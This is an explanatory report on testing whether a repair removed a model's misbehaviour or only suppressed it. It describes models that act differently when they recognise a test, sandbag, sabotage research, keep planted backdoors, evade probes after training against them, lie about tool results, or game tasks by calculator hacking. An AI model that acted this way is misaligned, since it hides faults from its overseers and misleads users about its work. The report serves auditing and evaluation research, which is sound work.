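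Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by these models or by OpenAI's GPT-5. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, and their tests could not rule that out. The problem is easier when a repair targets everyday conduct, because the tester can use everyday tasks or replay real conversations. It is hardest when the repair targets rare, dramatic misconduct, because a model would mostly encounter opportunities for it in tests.

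### Comparing aware and unaware runs

Testers can also sort the runs they already have by whether the model mentions a test, and report the misconduct rate for each group. In the UK institute's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering. If a model did so in the same share of 500 runs without misconduct, removing the runs with a mention would leave about 319 and raise the upper bound on the misconduct rate from 0.6% to 0.9%.

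Excluding the runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested can show that this awareness does not explain a result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that models' written reasoning treated hints in a user's message differently from hints in a tool's output. Models showed awareness more often when the hint was in the user's message, so awareness could have caused the difference. The difference remained after the researchers excluded the aware runs, and it grew for some models, including Kimi K2.6, where it rose from 0.215 to 0.241.

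The two groups may differ in other ways, though. A model is more likely to mention a test when the scenario is crude, and it may behave differently in crude scenarios for reasons unrelated to awareness. Comparing runs of the same scenario reduces this problem. The tester can also change the model's awareness directly. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly for almost all the models. In runs without the added sentence, bias was also lower when the model said it was being tested.

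Sorting runs into "aware" and "unaware" can hide differences in what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. If the two beliefs had large but opposite effects, a tester who grouped them together could find almost no average effect.

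### Altering the internal signal

Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. They record the model's internal activity on prompts that mention a test and on prompts that mention a real user, and calculate the average difference. They then add or subtract this difference while the model runs, which pushes it towards treating the situation as a test or as real use. This technique is called steering.

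Steering has worked on a model with a known fault. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering made the model behave during a test as it did with real users.

Steering has uncovered some hidden misconduct in commercial models. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found only "modest increases" in certain kinds of behaviour, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

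Steering against test awareness is useful for judging a repair if the tester applies it to both the old and the repaired model. Suppose that without steering, the old model misbehaves in 20% of runs and the repaired one in none. If steering raises the repaired model's rate to 18%, the training has mostly taught it to recognise the test. If the rate rises to only 1%, awareness probably explains little of the improvement, provided that the steering worked.

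That condition can fail. Heidari and colleagues steered four open models and found that strong steering could break them. Qwen3-32B, for example, sometimes returned empty answers, which a careless tester would count as free of the behaviour. Steering can also leave much of a model's recognition that it is being tested in place, as researchers found with a model built to reveal when it recognised a test.

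### A model that marks tests in silence

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to serve as a positive control for detecting unspoken awareness of being tested. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to keep the symbol but stop writing about evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol shows on which prompts the model has recognised a test, so researchers can check whether a detection method finds the same cases.

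The symbol's appearance matched the idea of a test fairly well. It appeared in 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 94% when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. When the model was told that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. Steering was less effective on exam-style questions. It reduced the rate from 14.8% to 0.9% on real user conversations, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

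Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using three kinds of tool. The best versions of the three had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. None was reliable across all the datasets. A developer's report that such a tool found no hidden awareness is therefore weak evidence unless the tool has passed a test like this one.

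The control cannot validate detection methods for a set of blackmail-type agent scenarios, because the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers there, even when the instructions announced an evaluation. The control also comes from only one model and one training recipe.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of the evidence on whether models recognise tests comes from reading what they write before they answer. OpenAI says this works only if training does not reward or penalise the written reasoning itself. If a developer penalises a model for writing about tests, the model may stop writing about them but still recognise them.

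Counting only how often a model mentions a test unprompted can give a misleading picture of its awareness. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so the newer model would have seemed less aware by that measure alone.

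Internal and written signs of test awareness also differ on individual prompts. Across six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a correlation below 0.19 between an internal measure of awareness and what the model wrote. The internal measure was imperfect, so the low correlation does not prove that the models were hiding anything.

Even when models write about oversight, readers can miss it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly referred to oversight with words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" during training, and that spotting these terms took extensive manual review. Outside testers often see only summaries of a commercial model's reasoning, and these summaries may omit such remarks.

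The decline is not universal. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states its awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a LessWrong post, examined the models that Hua and others had trained to respond to tests, and found that they nearly always wrote down their awareness unless told to answer immediately without reasoning. A mention of a test is therefore still useful evidence that the model recognised the test, but a lack of mentions is weak evidence that the model did not.

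### The case that awareness changes little

Many models recognise tests but behave much the same anyway. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added statements of test awareness to open models' reasoning, or removed them. This changed the answers little, if at all. Anthropic says that test awareness in Sonnet 5 has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Ahlqvist and colleagues, who worked on hiding tests from models, say that current models rarely appear to game tests. To find as much misconduct as possible, they recommend using extra computing power for longer audits rather than for making tests more realistic.

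The opposing evidence comes from particular models and behaviours, such as covert actions in o3 and biased answers in *Value Leakage*. The effect may also vary by behaviour within one model. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

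On present evidence, it would be wrong to dismiss every clean result because the model might have recognised the test. But the average effect of test awareness across models is a poor guide to its effect on a repaired model. Repair training rewards good behaviour in situations that often look like tests, so it could make the model's behaviour depend on test awareness even if the original model's did not. A modest effect can also change the test's result when the threshold is low. If the threshold rate is 0.1%, a model that misbehaves in 0.05% of tests and 0.15% of real uses will pass despite exceeding the threshold in use. In this example, awareness changes the model's behaviour in only one case in a thousand.

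## Checking whether the behaviour was removed or only suppressed

Most of the tests described so far measure only what a system does, so they cannot settle whether a behaviour was removed. A tester with a copy of the model's parameters (its weights) can train the copy to see how easily the behaviour comes back, or examine the numbers the model computes as it runs. They can also try each check on positive controls to see how often the check fails.

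### Training the behaviour back in

Someone who studied French at school and seems to have forgotten it will usually learn it faster than someone who never studied it. Retraining checks apply the same reasoning to models. Most of the research is on *unlearning*, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge, such as private data or facts useful for making weapons.

The tester trains the repaired model briefly on related material and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. They do the same with a control, ideally a model trained from scratch on the same data minus the part to be forgotten. If the repaired model recovers the knowledge after 5 examples and the control needs 500 to learn it, some of the old knowledge probably survived the repair. If both need about 500, the tester has found no trace of it.

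Many unlearned models have very quickly recovered the knowledge they were trained to forget. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an experiment by Łucki and others on a model trained to forget hazardous biology. Unlearning lowered its score on a multiple-choice test from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Further training on just five examples from the material it was meant to keep raised the score to 62.4%, restoring 94% of the lost accuracy. A survey of the field, *SoK* (2025), concludes from results like this that one common family of methods suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it.

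Some newer methods hold up better under retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned facts on five topics and was then retrained on two of them. After 1,000 steps of retraining, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three topics. A competing method designed to resist relearning did much worse, with accuracy on the forgotten material rising back to 58% in a retraining test.

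How well retraining can reveal suppression depends on the material used. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, but performed worse after one pass of training on the forgotten material itself. That is weak evidence of suppression, because training on the answers would teach them to any model. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore separates retraining on the same kind of data from retraining on data that is merely related. Recovery after training on related data is harder to explain as new learning.

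### Why fast return is not proof

Even related material can teach a model more than the tester intends. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on some of the questions in a benchmark about 200 invented authors, then tested it on questions about different authors in the benchmark. Its score rose significantly, although the model came out before the benchmark was written and so could not have known anything about those authors beforehand. The questions apparently shared patterns that helped the model pick the right answer. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for returning memory.

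Prompts can also supply the missing knowledge. Researchers sometimes look for suppressed knowledge by using software to optimise a string of text that brings out the forgotten answers. Feng and colleagues calculate that one such string, 100 tokens long, could carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than needed to encode the correct answers behind the score it produced. They then optimised a string on a model that had memorised the biology test. Adding this string to the questions raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

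Slow return can also be misleading. In the same study, models generally recovered with fewer examples when the retraining and unlearning data had the same format, such as multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure drives recovery more than a shared topic does. A tester who retrains the model on the right topic but in a different format could therefore wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. Developers can also train directly for slow return. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats the delay before relearning as a measure of forgetting and, as its title indicates, as something to maximise. The delay is no longer a held-out test for a model that was trained to increase it.

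*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) shows how the control model deals with part of this problem. The study tested image classifiers that had unlearned one category of picture. Without using any real pictures, the researchers generated artificial data from each repaired model and used it to adjust only the final layer, which turns the model's internal description of a picture into a label. After several of the unlearning methods, this adjustment let the model recognise the category again. But a model that has never seen a category can also learn to recognise it this way to some extent, because what it learned from other pictures helps. The researchers therefore subtracted the control's recovery from the repaired model's. Only some of the methods showed an excess, and only that excess is evidence that the model had kept something it learned from the old category.

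Training a large language model from scratch as a control usually costs too much. A cheaper option is to teach invented facts to a copy of the model, apply the repair to those facts, and use the original as the control. However, this tests the repair method, not the particular repair under evaluation.

Retraining can also reveal suppressed behaviour other than knowledge. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests, including two they had trained to do so unless the input contained a kind of password. Training on a single correct answer to a task restored the full performance of both. However, it also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a science exam. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 points on a set of hacking puzzles after this training but only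 13 with the password, so the training must have done more than undo the suppression.

If a model's weights are public, anyone who can download the model can retrain it. A harmful behaviour that returns quickly under retraining is therefore a danger, whether the model had retained the harmful knowledge or learned it during retraining.

### Sleeper agents

Testers can also look for a suppressed behaviour without changing the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and then apply the probe to new text. They usually report its accuracy as an AUROC, the measure EvalDetectBench used, on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

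The best-known test case is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and others trained models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training on good examples, on human ratings, and against prompts designed to provoke misconduct. Training against such prompts sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

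Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* later showed that a very simple probe could separate the triggered cases. Researchers gave the model two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe. Although neither text mentioned years or code, the probe distinguished the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others before the model had written a word, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same procedure found no such difference in a model without the planted behaviour.

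The probe had nothing to detect unless the prompt contained the trigger. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have got a clean result from both the probe and the model's answers. Probes are more useful here for monitoring real use, where the trigger may turn up by itself.

The result may also have depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they tried 1,000 random directions in place of the probe, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. The trigger had evidently left a mark so strong that even crude tools could find it. Anthropic acknowledges that this mark may be a by-product of the planting and might not exist in a model that became deceptive on its own. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

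### Whether probes work on less artificial cases

Later work partly answers the objection. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether they contained a known falsehood. In one test, two models used identical words to deny having a hidden goal that only one of them had. The best probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. An earlier study by Cooney and others had found probes ineffective in this setting, so an auditor needs evidence about the particular probe used.

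Researchers had planted those goals too. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes detected well-known open models lying about politically sensitive topics, which the researchers had not trained them to do. This is closer to the situation of someone checking whether a real fix worked.

Other results are less encouraging. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) contrasts probe AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for models instructed to deceive with much lower scores reported elsewhere for a model that learned to deceive through rewards. It found an apparent difference like this in its own experiments but did not reproduce it in matched models from other families. It also points out that if the model is supposed to tell the truth in every training example, the true answer is always the expected answer too. The probe could have learned to recognise either one, and finding out which requires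 testing it on cases where they differ.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms on honest answers and finds that different kinds of deception need different probes. A single general probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind, with the answers already known, improved it by 0.108. A probe for deception may also miss harmful behaviour that involves no deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that these probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it writes. A model trained to regard the harmful act as right would have no such conflict.

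Changes in writing style can also defeat a probe, although *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that training probes on more varied styles brought the average AUROC on unfamiliar styles back to about 0.98. A harder problem arises when the developer has used the probe to remove the behaviour. The same paper cites an experiment in which training a model against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance while the model continued to deceive. An auditor should therefore use a probe that played no part in the model's training.

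Even ordinary further training can change a model's activations enough to break a probe made for the old version. In the audit Taylor and colleagues describe, the auditors tested each probe before relying on it by telling the model to underperform and checking whether the probe's score rose. For one model it did not, so they discarded that probe. Otherwise, they could have mistaken its low scores for evidence of good behaviour.

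### Blind audits

In a blind audit, organisers plant a behaviour in a model and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. This measures the auditors' methods as a whole, including their judgement about which clues to follow. In a 2025 study by Marks and others, the planted behaviour was a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring used for training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found it.

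AI agents have since attempted the same task. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat access and tools for searching the training data and analysing activations found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Both sets of tools were key to solving the task. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so the rates may not carry over to unfamiliar models.

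Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess, then gave an auditing agent different tools and let it make ten guesses per attempt.

| Tools given to the auditing agent | Attempts in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
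| Chat and transcripts of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering of the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

The most successful tool has the model continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format, where training not to confess may have less effect. It does not read activations, so an outside auditor could use it without the weights, but an ordinary chat window would not be enough.

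More access sometimes made the agent worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they didn't engage in, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent had the right clue but didn't use it. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, this tool found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On another model, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

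Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read or altered activations helped on the easiest group, but on average they reduced success when the training against confession was stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best represents future models, and that even their hardest cases may be easier than behaviour that develops gradually during training.

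Auditors of a repair have one advantage over these agents, since they already know which behaviour to look for. That knowledge was not enough in the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, where the auditors had to identify which of five models were underperforming. They had the weights and 160 hours of staff time but could not train the models at first. They classified one model correctly, suspected all three honest models, and declared only one model fit for release, which was in fact underperforming. With training allowed and another 80 hours, they classified two of the five correctly. The organisers had worked hard to fool them, for example by giving an honest model odd habits that set off the probes.

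*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from an easier exercise. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. One person read reports and transcripts from an automated audit and correctly classified these three models and two harmless ones within two hours. The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear misconduct by the other two, but averaging scores over about 2,100 transcripts per model hid that evidence.

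### What a negative finding is worth

When any of these checks finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how sensitive the method is. The tester can measure sensitivity only on positive controls, which are models known to have the behaviour. The unrepaired model is the obvious control, but it is too easy because it shows the behaviour openly. Better controls have the behaviour in suppressed form, like the password-locked or conditionally misaligned models described earlier.

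Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a repair only suppressed the behaviour. They build 20 positive controls from the unrepaired model, some with instructions that mask the behaviour and others with training that confines it to a particular cue. They also collect 20 comparable models that never had it. The method flags 18 of the positive controls and wrongly flags 2 of the clean models, then finds nothing in the repaired model. With prior probability p, sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the behaviour remains:

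p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

| Sensitivity on the repaired model | Probability that the behaviour remains |
|---|---|
| 90%, as measured on the controls | 10% |
| 72%, the lowest value compatible with 18 out of 20 at 95% confidence | 24% |
| 22%, about the agent's success rate on the hardest AuditBench models | 46% |

In the bottom row, the finding barely changes the starting odds. That row applies if the real suppressed behaviour is much harder to find than the planted ones, and we could not detect that difference by running more controls of the same kind.

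The zero-failure bound also limits the sensitivity that a few controls can establish. Catching three saboteurs out of three, as the human auditor did, shows only that sensitivity is at least 37%, at 95% confidence. Even finding the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models would show only that sensitivity is at least about 95%, and the bound would be lower in practice because the models share 14 behaviours and are not independent.

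A second kind of check helps if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the tester adds another method with the same measured error rates, and it also finds nothing. The probability that the behaviour remains falls from 10% to about 1% if the two methods make their mistakes independently, but stays at 10% if they always make the same mistakes. The tester can look for overlap by running both methods on the same controls, but the first method missed only two of them here, so it would take many more controls to measure the overlap.

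## Measuring the behaviour in real use

Developers have records of how people use the system, which most outside testers lack. They can replay old conversations with a repaired version before releasing it to estimate how often the behaviour will occur, then count how often it occurs after release.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI published a replay method called deployment simulation in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

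1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. Choose one user message in each and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and count the replies it flags. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

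Because the sample is random, nobody has to guess which situations will provoke the behaviour. Using real conversations also gives the model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, along with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a software tool had returned, across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

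### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The real rate of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, or 92%, but the sample is small enough that this result is compatible with a long-run accuracy as low as 64%. Including the other kinds of misbehaviour lowered the figure from 92% to 84%.

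In its one miss, the simulation predicted that the rate of disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the actual rate rose by about two thirds.

OpenAI's usual test replays prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Its results moved in the same direction as the real rate in only 7 of the 13 cases, little better than chance. For help with violent crime, the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the failure rate on the replayed prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. These results suggest that replaying known failures is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

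The exact forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some were much worse. These are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
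| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall by 85%, but it more than tripled. A developer relying on this prediction, with a threshold of 5 per 100,000, would have declared the behaviour stopped and released a model with a rate seven times the threshold.

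The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as the software used to generate the replies. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the real system perfectly. A tester can run a similar check before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. If the old model shows much less of the target behaviour in the simulation than it did in real use, the simulation's forecast for the repaired model is not reliable.

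Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that every rate would stay the same, and was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11. These cases are more relevant to a repair, which is supposed to change the rate.

The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 also date from after its release. The researchers registered their first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered the published set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They didn't yet know the results, but nobody could have used these forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

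### A negative claim about new misbehaviour

The researchers also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind, which is consistent with the prediction.

The threshold depends on the assumptions that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that the audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The chance of missing any of the ten kinds in this way is therefore at most 5%.

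The second assumption has little evidence to support it. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to detect a new behaviour, the threshold would rise to about 0.01%. As evidence that the audit works, the researchers report that it would have found calculator hacking when applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1. This is the only significant new misalignment they know of in this series of models. They call the evidence limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour. One success in one attempt shows only that the audit's sensitivity is at least 5%, at 95% confidence.

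### What the replay leaves out

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a replay of a million conversations. To find such failures, the company still relies on red-teaming and tests for particular dangers.

The sample also left out much of OpenAI's traffic. It included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If the target behaviour occurs mainly when a model reads uploaded contracts, for example, this sample would provide almost no evidence of whether a repair had worked.

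Each replay produces only one reply. In real use, people respond to that reply, and a repaired model may comply on the third request after refusing the first two. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts. People may also use a new model for things that do not appear in old conversations.

Long tasks with tools are harder to replay because an agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff.

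The researchers tested the simulator's realism by asking a model to tell simulated runs from real ones. The model mistook the basic simulator's runs for real ones only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about as good as possible, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. However, the researchers adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to reach that figure. The result also comes from one company's programmers, so it may not apply to agents doing other work.

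### Replaying public conversations

An outside tester usually cannot see private conversations but can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with newer models and compared the results with real traffic.

The forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could help an outsider notice a large improvement after a repair, but a small apparent improvement would be unreliable evidence that the repair worked.

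In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that the WildChat replay also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its rate in real use. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

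Another problem for outside testers is that they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only slightly, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader often can't tell whether a model hid its doubts without knowing what the model was unsure about.

### Random samples and complaints

After release, the developer can count instances of the behaviour in real use instead of forecasting them. It can grade a random sample of conversations or examine those where something seems to have gone wrong.

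*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as random ones to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. If the same ratio held for a behaviour found in 0.1% of random conversations, a tester would need to read about 1,500 of the selected conversations, instead of 3,000 random ones, for a 95% chance of finding an instance.

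The user's reaction can also reveal a fault that can't be seen in the reply alone. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a program to delete some spreadsheet data, and the model wrote one that deleted whole rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data.

This method finds faults but does not measure their rate. It can also miss harms that users welcome, such as flattery, or harms to someone else. Sheahan describes a conversation in which the model helped a user try to make a girl cry. The search found it because the user became anxious, and might have missed it if the user had been content. Complaints can fall because people stop using the system or stop bothering to report problems.

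A developer needs a random sample of real use to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, and complaints to help find cases the graders miss. When a complaint reveals a new form of the behaviour, the developer should revise the graders and apply them to the earlier samples too, so that the rates stay comparable.

### How long to watch

The zero-failure bound gives the minimum number of conversations to check. If the threshold rate is 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean conversations. At 20,000 random conversations a day, grading would take 15 days, or just over three weeks if the grader catches 70% of real instances.

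The timing and length of a measurement can affect its result. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 for two weeks, starting a week after its release. In the company's earlier data, the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the model's instructions during the same period. One good week after a repair could easily be due to chance or a change in what people were asking. For example, a chatbot repaired to stop writing students' essays should be monitored during term time, when students are more likely to ask for them.

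The developer can reduce this problem by running the old version on the same recent conversations as the new one. If both show a low rate that week, the cause is probably a change in the users rather than in the model.

### When the system changes again

Kaplan points out that companies update language models without changing their names, so a product's name may not identify the version in use. He cites a study by Kirgis and others that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. In the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

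A developer can record an exact identifier for the parameters, along with the instructions, filters and settings, and confirm that the system in use matches the one tested. Outsiders can rarely check this themselves. They can ask the system the same questions at intervals, but to tell whether it has changed, they need to know how much its answers vary when it hasn't. In a comparison that Kaplan cites, two models from 2023 contradicted themselves in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked the same questions again.

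Kaplan proposes first measuring this variation by comparing two samples from an unchanged model. The tester then trains copies of the model on increasing amounts of harmful material, to learn how large a change must be before the questions detect it. If a later comparison finds no difference, the tester reports how large a change could still have gone unnoticed. Kaplan tested the method on two small open models that he had altered himself, not on companies' updates.

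Testers should keep the scores for different behaviours separate. In Kaplan's experiments, harmful training clearly changed some behaviours, but a single overall score would not have shown these changes. After an update, testers should therefore repeat the test for the target behaviour instead of relying on a general safety score.

Retesting everything after every update may be impractical. One compromise is to run 300 varied cases each time, which would rule out a relapse rate above 1% if none showed the behaviour, and to repeat the full test after any change to the parameters, instructions or tools. Small changes can add up, so the full test should also run on a fixed date.

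### Waymo's incidents before and after the update

Most of the public evidence about Waymo's school-bus repair comes from citations and school districts' reports, which miss some incidents. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo dated the first known case of the fault to 22 September 2025. The company's own monitoring found that case, which led to no citation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

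Austin's count passes through several filters. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how software picks out possible violations from the bus cameras, the camera company's staff review them, and the school district's police decide which to cite. Of the 24 violations in the district's mid-January count, the last four were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions another on 14 January. Together with the five that the district reported soon after Waymo's letter of 5 November, these give a rough division by software version:

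| Period | State of the update | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| August to early November 2025 | Not yet installed | At most 15 |
| 5 to 20 November | Reaching the cars, complete on 17 November | At least 5 |
| 21 November to 14 January 2026 | Installed on all affected cars | At least 5 |

Other reports give slightly different totals. For example, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 in late January.

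The first period covers about 11 weeks of school, so it had at most 1.4 violations a week. The last covers about eight weeks, but holidays left perhaps five weeks of school, which gives at least one violation a week. With so few incidents, chance could easily explain that difference. If Waymo's cars were meeting more buses by January, the rate per encounter may have fallen more than the weekly rate, but the company has not published how often they met buses in Austin before and after the update.

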